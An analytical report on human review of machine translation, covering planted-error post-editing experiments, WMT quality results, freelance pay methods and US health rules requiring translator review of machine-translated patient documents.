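Auditors have incentives too, since the company under audit usually chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of this arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their plants cut pollution.

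None of this shows that translation auditors lie. They have less need to than pollution auditors, who must report a measurement, because they can honestly report that the records were complete. The repeated measurements are more useful as a model for translation audits. The equivalent would be for a second linguist to compare a few pages of each sampled job with the source, which would cost more but would test the revision itself as well as the file.

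There is also good evidence that certified firms do better on some measures. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, compared nearly 1,000 firms in California, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar firms that did not. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, employment and average earnings. Better-run firms may be more likely to seek certification, and matching can only partly correct for this. The study also measured business results and working conditions rather than product defects.

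The translation studies also contain some encouraging signs. One of the three companies that replied to Barros credited standardised processes with higher productivity and better products. Schnierer found that a large majority of the certified Austrian companies worked with set criteria for revision, and concluded that the standards seem to influence what companies do. Even an interviewee who rejected standards on principle told Schnierer that documenting a process makes people think about it.

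But Barros, Schnierer, and Rasmussen and Schjoldager all studied procedures. None of them compared the error rates of certified and uncertified providers, so their work can't show whether a certified company's translations contain fewer mistakes.

McNab makes a more modest case for certification. A purchasing department may be unable to judge a translation workflow, but it can understand that an outsider has audited one. McNab concedes that compliance does not guarantee excellence. The association has an interest in this argument because it owns a certification body, but the argument is reasonable. For a company choosing between 20 unfamiliar agencies, a certificate is an easy way to rule out those that have no revisers.

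Certification is a poor way to find out what happened to a particular leaflet. The contract could instead entitle the client to the reviser's report on corrections, which ISO 17100 already requires the reviser to give to the TSP. If the report is empty, the client can pay another linguist to compare a page or two with the source, starting with the dosage.

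## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

Human reviewers catch many errors but also miss many. In one experiment, professional translators who had the source text on screen but worked without any aids fixed 44 percent of the serious errors that researchers had planted in machine-translated texts.

### Thirteen planted errors

In *QE4PE* (2025), Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues had 24 freelance translators post-edit machine translations of 64 English documents. Twelve translators worked into Italian and twelve into Dutch. The documents were biomedical abstracts and social media posts, about 8,700 words in total. The translations came from NLLB, an open neural translation model that is older and weaker than today's large language models. The researchers added 13 critical errors to the translations by hand, the same ones in both languages. For example, they removed a negation, swapped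 two numbers and changed acronyms.

The translators worked in four groups of six, with three people per language in each. One group saw the plain text. The other three saw it with likely errors highlighted, each using a different source for the highlights: the edits of other professionals, a quality estimation model trained on human error annotations, or the translation model's uncertainty.

The table groups the planted errors by type and shows how often translators fixed them.

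| Type of planted error | Number of errors | Fixed without highlights | Fixed with highlights (average of three groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong acronym | 4 | 4% | 38% |
| Wrong or swapped numbers | 2 | 42% | 67% |
| Negation removed or verb reversed | 2 | 58% | 58% |
| Other (wrong names and terms, over-literal translations, an addition) | 5 | 70% | 79% |
| All | 13 | 44% | 61% |

Of the six translators who worked without highlights, three restored the missing negation, only one fixed the swapped numbers, and none fixed any of three wrong acronyms. The swapped numbers are the error most like a dosage line with a 6 in place of an 8.

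With only 13 errors and six people per group, the rate for any one type of error is very rough. The editing tool also had no spellchecker or glossary, and a glossary might have helped participants catch the acronym errors. But the participants were professionals, nearly all had more than two years' experience, and most post-edited regularly.

The pattern fits the worry that errors are harder to spot in fluent output. All six translators removed an added passage, and five corrected a title that the machine had supposedly translated word for word. A reader might notice either problem from the translation alone. But a wrong acronym reads as smoothly as the right one, so finding it requires checking the source. The experiment wasn't designed to compare fluent errors with clumsy ones, so this evidence is only suggestive.

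### Pointing at the error is not enough

Highlights helped overall. The three groups that had them fixed 60 to 63 percent of the planted errors. But translators who saw highlights based on the model's uncertainty left 40 percent of the errors unfixed, even though those highlights marked all 13 errors in both languages.

One likely reason is false alarms. The highlights covered 16 percent of the Italian text and 20 percent of the Dutch, and the translators changed only about a quarter or a fifth of what was highlighted. A translator who has dismissed four highlights in a row may well dismiss the fifth. A highlight also doesn't show what is wrong, so the translator still has to check the English.

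Highlights could even make post-editors more likely to miss errors that aren't highlighted. The trained model did not mark the added passage in either language. Three of the six translators using its highlights removed the addition, compared with all six who worked without highlights. Six people are too few to prove that the highlights drew attention away from the rest of the text, but this is the risk when a program decides which sentences a post-editor reads closely.

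Sarti and colleagues also had other translators annotate the errors in a sample of 148 segments, before and after post-editing. The counts below are averages for the three translators in each group, and they include any new errors the post-editors made.

| Version | Italian: major | Italian: minor | Dutch: major | Dutch: minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw machine output | 55 | 95 | 39 | 95 |
| Post-edited without highlights | 19 | 79 | 24 | 77 |
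| With highlights from other professionals' edits | 6 | 38 | 32 | 88 |
| With highlights from the model's uncertainty | 42 | 77 | 18 | 66 |
| With highlights from the trained model | 28 | 71 | 30 | 104 |

Without highlights, the Italian translators cut major errors by about two-thirds and the Dutch translators by less than 40 percent. Most minor errors remained in both languages. The Dutch group that used the trained model's highlights delivered texts with 134 errors, as many as the raw output had, although fewer of them were major.

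The same highlights also raised the share of text that Italian translators edited from 5 percent to between 12 and 16 percent, and lowered the Dutch translators' share from 14 percent to between 9 and 11 percent. The researchers suspect a cultural difference, but with three people per group, individual habits could also explain much of the contrast.

In a questionnaire afterwards, most translators said the highlights had neither influenced their editing nor helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, but the results for the planted errors suggest they were wrong. A company that judges its review process by asking the reviewers may therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

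### Errors fixed, missed and added

Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, traced what happened to each machine error in French translations of 24 English abstracts of natural language processing papers. Three commercial engines (DeepL, Systran and eTranslation) produced the translations, and two groups post-edited them. The first group was made up of researchers in the field, who were encouraged to work on their own papers. The second was four people with a background in translation or linguistics, and could include students and professors.

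| | Researchers | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors corrected | 255 (72%) | 194 (54%) |
| Machine errors changed but still wrong | 30 (8%) | 33 (9%) |
| Machine errors left untouched | 68 (19%) | 131 (37%) |
| New errors introduced | 33 | 26 |

The researchers had a large advantage, since many of them knew exactly what the English should mean. They corrected more of the terminology in particular. But the translators stayed closer to the meaning of the source, while the researchers tended to omit more. The comparison supports few conclusions about translators in general, because one unusual person out of four can shift the result. All the errors the annotators rated critical were in one text by one translator.

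Both groups introduced about 13 new errors for every 100 they corrected. The researchers also replaced correct wording with other correct wording 99 times, and the translators did so 49 times. Counting both kinds of change, between a quarter and a third of all edits were to text that was already correct.

### Would a human draft fare any better?

The 56 percent miss rate can't be attributed to machine translation without a comparison with human translations. A direct test would plant the same 13 errors in human drafts and give them to comparable revisers. If those revisers caught nearly all of the errors, these results would look worse for post-editing.

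There is reason to think revisers have similar trouble. Their attention also tends to rest on the translation, and they correct errors of meaning better when a synthetic voice reads the source aloud to them. Human drafts do contain errors for them to catch. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined the professional translations used as references in nine evaluations of machine translation between 2022 and 2024. Annotators marked at least one error in 19 to 87 percent of the segments, depending on the language pair.

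Reviewers might check a draft more strictly if they believe a machine wrote it, or trust it more if they believe a colleague did. To isolate the effect of this belief, an experimenter has to vary what participants are told while keeping the text the same. Li and Daems (2025), in *Does the perceived source of a translation...*, studied this question with 16 student translators working from Chinese into English. They note that some scholars argue revision and post-editing are becoming more alike as neural translation improves. A study with 16 students can detect only a large effect, so it could not rule out a modest difference among professionals.

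Any detection rate also depends on who decides what counts as an error. In the 2025 evaluation by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), the annotators' only job was to mark errors in translations and score the result. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, measured how well the annotators agreed by giving them the same control texts. The average correlation between two annotators' scores was only 0.23 for English to Chinese, which had 39 annotators, and 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, which had three. Studies that plant errors largely avoid this problem because the experimenters know exactly what they changed.

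### What a second reader adds

The planted errors allow a rough estimate of the value of a second reader, whom ISO 17100 requires and ISO 18587 apparently does not.

If two readers each miss a share *m* of the errors and their misses are independent, the share that both miss is *m*². If their misses have a correlation of ρ, that share is *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*). When ρ is 1, the second reader catches nothing that the first one missed.

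The translators without highlights missed 56 percent of the 13 errors, or 7.3 each on average. If two of them missed errors independently, together they would leave 4.1. But their misses were clearly related. Everybody missed the same three acronyms, so adding more readers from this group would not have helped catch those.

The results for each error give a better estimate. Across the 15 possible pairs of the six translators, an average of 5.1 errors get past both members, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.3. Some of these pairs are artificial because they combine an Italian translator with a Dutch one. Pairs working in the same language would miss between 4.8 and 6.3 errors, depending on how the misses were split between the languages. The second reader therefore catches somewhere between one and two and a half of the seven errors that the first one missed.

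This is only a calculation from the results of people who worked separately. A real second reader sees a text that a colleague has already approved, which may make them less suspicious. But they could also catch errors that the first reader introduced, which the calculation leaves out.

The formula suggests choosing a second reader who is not only good but also misses different errors from the first. A reviser under ISO 17100 has the same competences and qualifications as the translator, so their blind spots are likely to overlap. The French experiment suggests that a subject specialist checking the terminology and a translator checking the meaning might make a better pair. Both would have to compare the text with the source, because a monolingual reviewer might miss a wrong acronym as easily as the six translators did.

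### When errors become rare

The planted errors were among many ordinary ones because Sarti and colleagues had chosen documents that were difficult for the translation model. The post-editors therefore had constant reminders that the output could be wrong, and they would have fewer with a better model.

Suppose one sentence in 200 contains a serious error. A post-editor who checks every sentence against the source will find no serious error in 199 of every 200. If they start to skim, the result will be the same on most days, and nobody will complain. Researchers who study visual search tasks, such as screening airport baggage, have repeatedly found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. People stop looking sooner and need more evidence before deciding that a target is present.

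The evidence from translation is thinner. In the French experiment, DeepL produced the best raw output and post-editors changed it least, making about 10 edits per 100 words compared with 14 for Systran. Yet the finished DeepL texts scored 84.5 out of 100, below Systran's 89.7. This would fit with better output making people less careful. But the translators also did poorly with eTranslation, which had the worst raw output, so final quality did not simply fall as raw output improved. The researchers annotated only 24 abstracts across the three engines, and a few difficult ones could have produced the whole difference.

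Even if post-editors catch a smaller share of errors, the final text can still improve. Suppose an older translation engine makes 20 serious errors in a batch of leaflets and the post-editor catches 60 percent, leaving 8. A newer engine makes 5, and a less attentive post-editor catches 30 percent, leaving 3.5 on average. Patients are better off with the second batch, although the post-editor removed only one or two errors from it instead of 12. Both reviews would equally satisfy a process-based mandate, and a client who saw only the finished leaflets would probably conclude that the review had improved.

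### How good is machine translation now?

In 2017, ISO assumed that no machine output equals human translation. That assumption no longer holds for many languages, at least on the texts in the main annual evaluation.

WMT asks developers to translate new texts and bases the final ranking on human scores rather than automatic metrics. It usually includes a professional human translation, which annotators score the same way as the machine output. Kim and colleagues traced how that human translation ranked in the campaigns that used detailed error annotation. It came first for five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but for none of the three in 2024.

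The 2025 evaluation covered more languages and used texts that the organisers had chosen for their difficulty. Human translation was in the top group for only 6 of the 15 language pairs that included it. The best system overall, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, equalled or beat the human translation in 10. These are some of the average scores out of 100. They are comparable within each row but not between rows, because the annotators and systems differed.

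| Language pair | Human translation | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |

A score of 70.5 for professional work suggests that the translation was weak, the annotators were unusually strict, or both. Kocmi and colleagues note that the human translations may not have gone through the checks that a sworn or published translation would. Annotators may also have preferred the machines' style. Kocmi told the podcast of the language-industry news outlet Slator that claims that machines match human translators are unreliable, partly because the human translators face fatigue and time pressure.

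The results show that raw machine output can match what one professional delivers under ordinary conditions, but not that it outperforms a careful translator and a reviser working together. For English to Russian, the best systems' unedited output is arguably already "comparable" to human translation, which is the goal of full post-editing under ISO 18587.

Human translation did better in 2026. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed that year's WMT scores for 16 language pairs and 44 systems, counting the human translations as systems. Human translation from scratch ranked first. But human translations existed for only six of the pairs, including English to Icelandic, Estonian and Japanese, where people had already led in 2025. Annotators also scored the systems on different, partly overlapping sets of texts, so the overall ranking is only a rough guide.

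### Does post-editing still improve the text?

Post-editing improves a text as long as people correct more errors than they introduce. With the older engines, they did so by a clear margin. In the French experiment, the average quality score rose from 62 for the raw output to 87 after the researchers' edits and 78 after the translators'.

The same data allow a rough estimate of when editing would stop reducing errors. The raw output had about 15 errors per abstract. The researchers corrected 72 percent of them and introduced 1.4 new ones per abstract. If those rates stayed the same, they would add as many errors as they corrected with an engine that made about 1.9 errors per abstract, because 72 percent of 1.9 is 1.4. For the translators, the figure is about 2. Below these levels, the edited text would contain more errors than the raw text.

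The rates at which post-editors miss and introduce errors probably change with the quality of the machine output. People edit less when the output is good, which gives them fewer chances to introduce errors, but they may also miss a larger share of the errors that remain. Simply counting errors is misleading too, because some are more serious than others. Correcting a wrong dose is worth introducing a few clumsy phrases. Still, a post-editor who feels obliged to change something in a good translation can easily make it worse.

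The 2026 WMT data come closest to testing this on current output, because they include human post-edits of machine translation. Kanojia and colleagues found that the rank of these texts depends heavily on how scores are averaged. Human post-editing ranks eighth when every segment counts equally, behind translation from scratch and six AI systems, but second when every document counts equally. The main reason is that a spoken document was a single segment while a software document could have dozens, so averaging by document gives far more weight to speech.

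Annotators marked 0.81 errors per segment in post-edited texts, fewer than the 1.22 in texts that people translated from scratch. But the post-edited texts had slightly more major errors, 0.36 per segment compared with 0.30. Major errors made up 44 percent of all errors in post-edited texts and 25 percent in texts translated from scratch. This is consistent with post-editors starting from a polished draft and leaving some of its major errors in place, although the two kinds of text may not have covered the same segments.

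In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), by contrast, a judge based on a large language model gave human post-editing the best average rank and placed human translation from scratch mid-table. The post-edited translations may have ranked higher because they were more polished, or only because they followed the structure of the source closely, as post-edited texts tend to do. A company that used such a judge to decide whether its post-editors add value could be measuring how closely their translations follow the source.

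These figures show that post-edited texts are not reliably better than the best unedited ones. But none of them compares a post-edited text with the raw output it started from, so they can't show whether the editing improved or worsened it.

### Where a person adds most

The answer varies with the type of text. Kanojia and colleagues built a set of AI translations by having a program choose among the outputs of seven models. On the 437 news segments where a comparison was possible, the scores of the AI set and the human post-edits differed by 0.3 points, well within the margin of error of more than 2 points either way. On spoken texts, the human post-edits scored 83.4 and the AI set 63.9.

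Much of that gap came from the program's choice of weaker models. On spoken texts where the program kept a translation from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the AI set did about as well as the strongest systems in the evaluation. But speech is difficult for those systems too, and in 2025 it was the hardest type of text, probably because the automatic transcripts contained errors. For some languages, the human translators began by correcting the transcript against the video. A post-editor who receives only a faulty transcript and its translation could compare them word by word and still miss the transcript's errors.

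A translation can also have a good average score and still contain very bad passages. Across all types of text, 15 percent of the segments in the AI set scored below 50, compared with 10.8 percent for human post-editing. For a website with thousands of product descriptions, the average may matter most. In a patient leaflet, one bad line can matter more than 149 good ones, so a reviewer could be worth paying for even if they leave the average unchanged.

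The differences between languages are larger still. For English to Icelandic, the best system of 2025 scored ten points below the human translation, which left a competent post-editor plenty to improve. For Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, the output was largely unusable, and systems often produced Swahili instead. The scoring may have been unsound, since even the human translation scored below 10 out of 100, but a post-editor given Swahili would still have to translate the text from scratch.

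Automatic checks are a poor substitute for a speaker of these languages. Kanojia and colleagues first used quality estimation models to pick the best translation of each document. For 54 of 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, the program that combined the models' scores chose a translation in the wrong language, nearly always Russian. The models had given high scores to fluent text without checking which language it was in. The researchers fixed this by adding a language detector, but anyone who reads Kazakh would have noticed the error immediately. Few people have a translation degree in these languages or can build up years of paid experience in them, so the standards' qualification rules make reviewers hardest to find where machine translations most need review.

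## How do time and pay affect the review?

Belgian translation agencies pay freelancers about 40 percent less per word for post-editing than for translation. Most of them pay by the word, so a post-editor who compares every sentence with the source takes longer than one who skims but earns no more. Yet only that comparison would reveal an error such as a wrong acronym in a fluent sentence.

### How much of the work is post-editing?

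The broadest figures come from ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025), organised jointly by trade associations, universities and the European Commission's language-industry group. Translation companies reported using MT in 50 percent of their projects, up from 40 percent a year earlier, and freelancers reported using it in 54 percent of theirs. A 2026 edition has followed, and the share has probably kept rising.

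Not all work that uses MT counts as post-editing in ISO's sense. Clients, mostly translation companies, had already machine-translated 24 percent of the freelancers' projects. The freelancers presumably chose MT themselves for most of the rest, and 69 percent said they sometimes do. Much of that work may therefore count as translation under ISO 17100, which requires a second reader.

National surveys cover post-editing more directly. Girletti and Lefer (2025) surveyed freelancers in Belgium and Switzerland for *Lost in compensation*. Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) surveyed members of Quebec's professional association for *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* and collected comparable figures from Britain and France.

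| Place and date | Who answered | Post-editing | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 2024 | 176 freelancers | 51% offer it | Girletti and Lefer |
| Switzerland, 2024–25 | 194 freelancers | 47% offer it | Girletti and Lefer |
| Quebec, late 2025 | 175 complete responses, from about 2,750 members invited | More agree than disagree that their work is shifting towards it | Bowker and Rodrigues |
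| UK, published 2025 | Mostly independent translators | 23.5% of their work on average | Bowker and Rodrigues |
| France, 2022 | Respondents to the translators' society's survey | 57% refuse it; about 20% of business for those who accept | Bowker and Rodrigues |

None of these surveys used a random sample. The European survey had 1,322 respondents in 50 countries, but 418 of them were students or university staff, and 88 percent of the companies had revenues below €5 million. ELIS Research warns that the answers reflect opinions and the mood of the market as well as facts. The large agencies that handle much of the world's commercial translation are barely represented. Freelancers who are angry about post-editing may also be more likely than others to answer a questionnaire about it.

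So post-editing is common, but it is still a minority of the work for the typical freelancer in these surveys. Slator's *Five Ways AI Reshaped the Translation Industry in 2025* reports that between 90 and 98 percent of respondents who use MT or large language models do "some level" of post-editing. This figure is much higher because it counts respondents who do any post-editing at all, which would include a company that corrects only one job in fifty.

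### Three ways to pay for the same job

Agencies mostly pay a discounted word rate, which is a price per word of the source text set below their translation rate. In 81 percent of the Belgian examples, the agency applied a further discount through the CAT tool, typically for sentences already in the translation memory. Everyone knows the price before the work starts, but the post-editor bears the risk that the machine's output is poor.

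With an **hourly rate**, the post-editor records the time spent and the client bears that risk.

**Payment by the amount of editing** is set after the job. Software compares the raw output with the finished text and counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, which is called the edit distance. The more the post-editor changed, the more the agency pays. The advantage over the discounted word rate is that a post-editor who has to rewrite half of a bad translation earns more for it.

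Suppose a machine translates a 5,000-word set of patient leaflets and makes a single error, a wrong dose. A careful post-editor compares every sentence with the source, which takes ten hours, and changes one number. Another post-editor skims the translation in five hours and changes nothing. The word and hourly rates below are close to the Belgian averages for agency work, €0.06 a word and €33 an hour. For payment by editing, I assume €0.10 for each changed word and €0.02 for each unchanged one, though real schemes differ.

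| Pricing method | Careful post-editor (10 hours) | Skimmer (5 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted word rate | €300, or €30 an hour | €300, or €60 an hour |
| Hourly rate | €330, or €33 an hour | €165, or €33 an hour |
| Amount of editing | €100.08, or €10 an hour | €100, or €20 an hour |

When paid by the amount of editing, a post-editor earns eight cents for catching the wrong dose. If the leaflets had contained no errors, the careful post-editor would have earned €100 for ten hours of reading, the lowest hourly pay in the table, even though the client would have learned that the leaflets were safe to print.

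The method also pays for unnecessary changes. A post-editor who missed the wrong dose but needlessly changed 1,500 words would earn €220. The post-editors in the French experiment made many such changes without being paid for each one.

Better translation engines make this worse, because there is less to edit but the post-editor still has to read 5,000 words in two languages to find the errors.

### Why not pay by the hour?

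Girletti and Lefer's *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction* (2025), a longer report on the Belgian data, found that 59 of 81 freelancers considered an hourly rate the most suitable pricing method for post-editing. But agencies paid by the source word in 63 of 79 examples and by the hour in only 9.

Agencies have reasons to avoid hourly rates, which make costs hard to predict and pay slow workers more than fast ones for the same work. Some translators dislike hourly rates too, because experience makes them quicker. In a 2024 focus group that Girletti and Lefer summarise, representatives of eight British translation companies rated hourly pay and payment by edit distance as the least useful methods, though they recognised that word rates can be bad for freelancers.

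But hourly pay is workable. Swiss freelancers charged by the hour in 44 of 62 examples of post-editing for direct clients, and their hourly rates for these clients were about the same for post-editing as for revision. Agencies in Switzerland split almost evenly between word rates and hourly rates. Direct clients may be easier to persuade or have less practice at bargaining.

An hourly rate protects careful reading only if the hours aren't capped. An agency that offers €33 an hour but caps the leaflets at five hours pays at most €165 for 5,000 words, which amounts to a word rate of 3.3 cents.

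### How fast do the rates assume people work?

The Belgian averages give a rough idea of how fast someone must work for per-word pay to match hourly pay. At 6 cents a word, a post-editor must process about 550 words an hour to earn the average hourly rate of €33. At 3 cents a word, a reviser must process about 1,260 words an hour to earn the average of €38. These are only estimates, since different people reported the per-word and hourly rates, only seven gave an hourly rate for post-editing, and a rounding error of half a cent matters a lot at these prices.

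At 550 words an hour, a post-editor has a little over two minutes for a 20-word sentence, and at 1,260 words an hour, just under one. That time has to include looking up terms and rewriting bad sentences, but it is enough to compare most sentences with their source. The average rates therefore don't force anyone to skim, but post-editors earn more per hour if they do.

A lower rate increases the pressure. Suppose the agency cuts its rate from 6 cents to 5, the median in the Belgian survey, so the fee for the leaflets drops from €300 to €250. A post-editor who still wants to earn €33 an hour now has about seven and a half hours for the job instead of nine. The review conforms as well as before, because the post-editor has the same degree, carries out the same steps and leaves the same records for the auditor.

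A lower per-word rate can be fair, since post-editing can be faster than translation, as it was in the study by Daems and colleagues. But a 40 percent discount leaves hourly earnings unchanged only if the post-editor works about 67 percent faster than a translator. The time savings have to come mainly from typing and working out how to phrase things, because the post-editor must read the same source text as the translator, plus the machine's version. An agency that sets its discount by assuming the engine saves more time than it does is in effect asking post-editors to read less.

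Pay surveys can't show how many errors this causes, because they record rates and opinions and nobody checks the respondents' translations. The European survey contains a few mixed hints about working conditions. Freelancers reported fewer rush jobs, perhaps only because they had less work. Their rating of companies' review practices fell almost to its 2021 level. The companies said they monitor revenue, gross margin and cash flow most, with client satisfaction now fourth. Only 16 percent used tools for evaluating quality.

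### The price of a second reader

The same rates put a price on the disagreement about whether post-edited text needs a reviser. These are the average freelance fees for 5,000 words from a Belgian agency, before CAT tool discounts and without the agency's own costs:

| Process | Fee |
|---|---|
| Translation, then revision by a second person | €500 + €150 = €650 |
| Post-editing alone | €300 |
| Post-editing, then revision by a second person | €300 + €150 = €450 |

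Post-editing alone costs less than half as much as the process ISO 17100 requires. Adding a reviser would use €150 of the €350 saved, and the job would still be cheaper than an unrevised human translation. For patient leaflets, that seems a good use of the money. But in about half of the Belgian agency examples, the reviser is also paid by the word, at a rate that assumes a fast pace, and so has the same reason to skim as the post-editor.

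### The case for quick and cheap reviews

Employers can reasonably reply that nobody would pay for careful reading of most of this text. With €100,000 for freelance fees, a company could have about 770,000 words translated and revised at the Belgian rates, or nearly 1.7 million words post-edited. If it has 1.7 million words of product descriptions and help pages, the first option leaves more than half of them untranslated, and customers who can't read the original can't use that text. TransPerfect (2026), a large translation vendor with an interest in the answer, surveyed 96 business leaders and found that 65 percent already use AI or machine-assisted translation and 40 percent expect flat translation budgets. With a flat budget, a company can translate more only by paying less per word.

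Full checking can also waste skilled labour. The European Association for Machine Translation's *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference* describes AIDA Agents, a commercial translation system. Its developers report that 70 to 98 percent of its segments on an industrial benchmark were ready to publish without post-editing. At those rates, between 5 and 75 segments in a job of 250 would still need work. If the segments are product descriptions and the worst outcome is an awkward sentence, it is hard to justify paying a linguist to read all 250 closely to improve five.

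It is hard to know which five. Another paper in the same *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference* combines ratings from several large language models to judge whether a translation is free of major and critical errors and can go out unedited. Such tools could make light checking much safer for low-stakes text, but for the leaflets, somebody would still have to decide how many missed doses are acceptable.

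I find the employers' case for the discount convincing for text about kettles but not for text about doses. In practice, the discount usually applies to post-editing whatever the text is about. A buyer who pays 6 cents a word for both gets the same amount of reading for both, unless the post-editor does extra reading unpaid.

### Who is left to do the checking?

Low pay may also affect who accepts the work. Only 21 percent of the Belgian respondents were satisfied with their pay for post-editing for agencies, the lowest satisfaction figure in Girletti and Lefer's report. In Britain, translators who do more post-editing tend to find their pay less fair. Only a quarter of respondents to the British translators' institute, ITI (2026), felt fairly paid for their experience, and experienced translators were less engaged with post-editing. In Quebec, 29 percent of respondents were thinking of leaving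 the profession because of AI.

People who think of leaving may not leave, and other results are more positive. In a 2024 survey of 600 people, most of them freelancers, about 70 percent said their rates had risen or stayed the same. Nearly two-thirds of the Belgians were satisfied with their job overall.

Still, if experienced people turn the work down, an agency can replace them with new translation graduates and still conform to ISO 18587. If a mandate sets credentials and steps but not time, the cheapest review that conforms is a rushed one by the least experienced person who qualifies.

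A client can change this through the contract. The job's specifications could cap the pace at, say, 600 words an hour and ask for the CAT tool's time records, where the tool keeps them. Post-editors would then gain nothing by finishing in half the time. The client could also split the fee into a fixed sum for comparing the whole text with its source and an hourly rate for any rewriting. The careful post-editor would then be paid for reading the leaflets even if every dose was right.

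## Which laws already depend on human review of AI text?

At least two laws attach consequences to whether a person has reviewed AI text. US health regulations require hospitals to have a qualified translator review machine translations of important documents. Review is optional under the EU AI Act, but anyone who uses AI to write or translate a published text on a matter of public interest must label it unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

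### Machine translation in American hospitals

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health reform, prohibits discrimination in health care on several grounds, including national origin. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) implements it through regulations, which it last rewrote in 2024. According to the National Health Law Program (2025), an advocacy group, the regulations cover virtually every organisation in the health care system.

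The machine translation clause is 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3). In the eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, from the government's continuously updated edition of its regulations, it applies if any of these conditions holds:

- The text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of a person with limited English.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

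A qualified human translator must then review the machine's output. Discharge instructions that include a dosage would probably meet all three conditions, while a notice of the cafeteria's opening hours would probably meet none. Two of the conditions concern how a mistake would affect the reader, which the suitability factors in ISO 18587 don't cover. But the hospital itself decides whether a document meets the conditions, and it saves a translator's fee on every document it classes as unimportant.

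A neighbouring clause, 45 CFR 92.4, defines a qualified translator as someone who has demonstrated proficiency in written English and another written language, can translate accurately and impartially, including specialist terms, and follows translators' ethical principles. It doesn't require a degree or years of experience. The nurse who would need 16 years of part-time work to qualify under ISO 17100 could qualify under this definition as soon as they demonstrated their ability. But the definition doesn't specify how to demonstrate it, so a hospital could accept weak evidence from a bilingual receptionist. Like the ISO standards, it doesn't require translators to show that they can find a machine's errors.

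The clause doesn't define "reviewed" either. HHS was more explicit in the rulemaking for the 2016 version of the regulations. According to Slator, it let providers rely on automated translation for written documents if a qualified translator checked the result for accuracy and corrected any mistakes. Checking for accuracy requires the source text. The current clause only implies this by requiring the reviewer to be a translator, since there would be little reason to require someone who knows both languages if they only had to read one.

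A separate paragraph of the regulations requires language services to be "accurate and timely". If a hospital's translator reviews the instructions but misses the wrong dose, the hospital has complied with the review clause and still delivered an inaccurate translation. One missed number might not put the hospital in breach overall, because its general duty is only to take "reasonable steps", but the review alone doesn't establish that it met its obligations.

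### Why HHS wanted a translator

In the 2016 rulemaking, HHS acknowledged that some automatic translation could cause serious misunderstandings in medical documents and that it was highly unreliable for certain languages. HHS's August 2022 proposal for the current regulations already included the review clause. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* linked the clause to a 2021 study of Google Translate in emergency rooms. All of this predates the systems that now match professional translators in some languages, so the case for the clause has weakened for Spanish but is still strong for languages that machines translate badly.

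In the 2024 rule, HHS also lists harms to patients who get no usable language help, including unnecessary readmissions, poor adherence to medication and misunderstood discharge instructions. About 10 percent of the US population has limited English. These harms are a reason to translate more, but a review requirement can lead to less translation if it makes the work slow or expensive.

Suppose a patient who reads only Armenian is ready to leave the emergency department at 10 p.m. with 550 words of instructions. At the pace implied by the Belgian post-editing rates, a review would take about an hour, if the hospital can find an Armenian translator. The hospital can't lawfully hand over the raw machine translation. It could have an interpreter read the instructions aloud over the phone, but then the patient would have no written instructions they could read at home.

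Templates solve part of this problem. A translator can review "Take one tablet every __ hours" once, and software can then copy the number into the blank without translating anything. This is safer than having a tired reviewer compare the same sentence 50 times a day. Templates don't help with a doctor's free-text notes, which often contain the exceptions that matter most for a particular patient.

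The clause also leaves a gap for newer systems. HHS describes machine translation as automated, text-based translation between languages, according to Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements*. That description covers a chatbot that translates an English discharge note into Armenian, but arguably not one that answers a patient's question directly in Armenian, because there is no English text to translate. A hospital might conclude that no translator has to check the answer, even though it could be just as wrong as a translated note.

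### Is anyone enforcing it?

The clause was still in the regulations on 20 July 2026. A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025, but only where they extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. HHS confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the other provisions remain in force.

The wider legal basis for language rights has become less secure. NILC's *Trump Administration’s Attempts to Dismantle Language Access* (2025), an immigrants' rights group's commentary on new Justice Department guidance, argues that the underlying civil rights law still stands. In 2026, HHS stopped using disparate impact to determine discrimination under Title VI, an older civil rights law, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). A practice has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but hurts one group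 more than others, as publishing instructions only in English does. The machine translation clause is a specific duty, so a breach doesn't depend on showing unequal effects. But an administration narrowing this area of law may not make the clause a priority.

There seems to be no public enforcement case about unreviewed machine translation, though HHS does pursue hospitals over communication with patients. In September 2026, it announced an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital over the care of a deaf patient in its emergency department (HHS, 2026). A deaf patient who gets no interpreter knows it immediately, whereas a patient who gets a fluent but wrong translation has no reason to complain until something goes wrong, and perhaps not even then.

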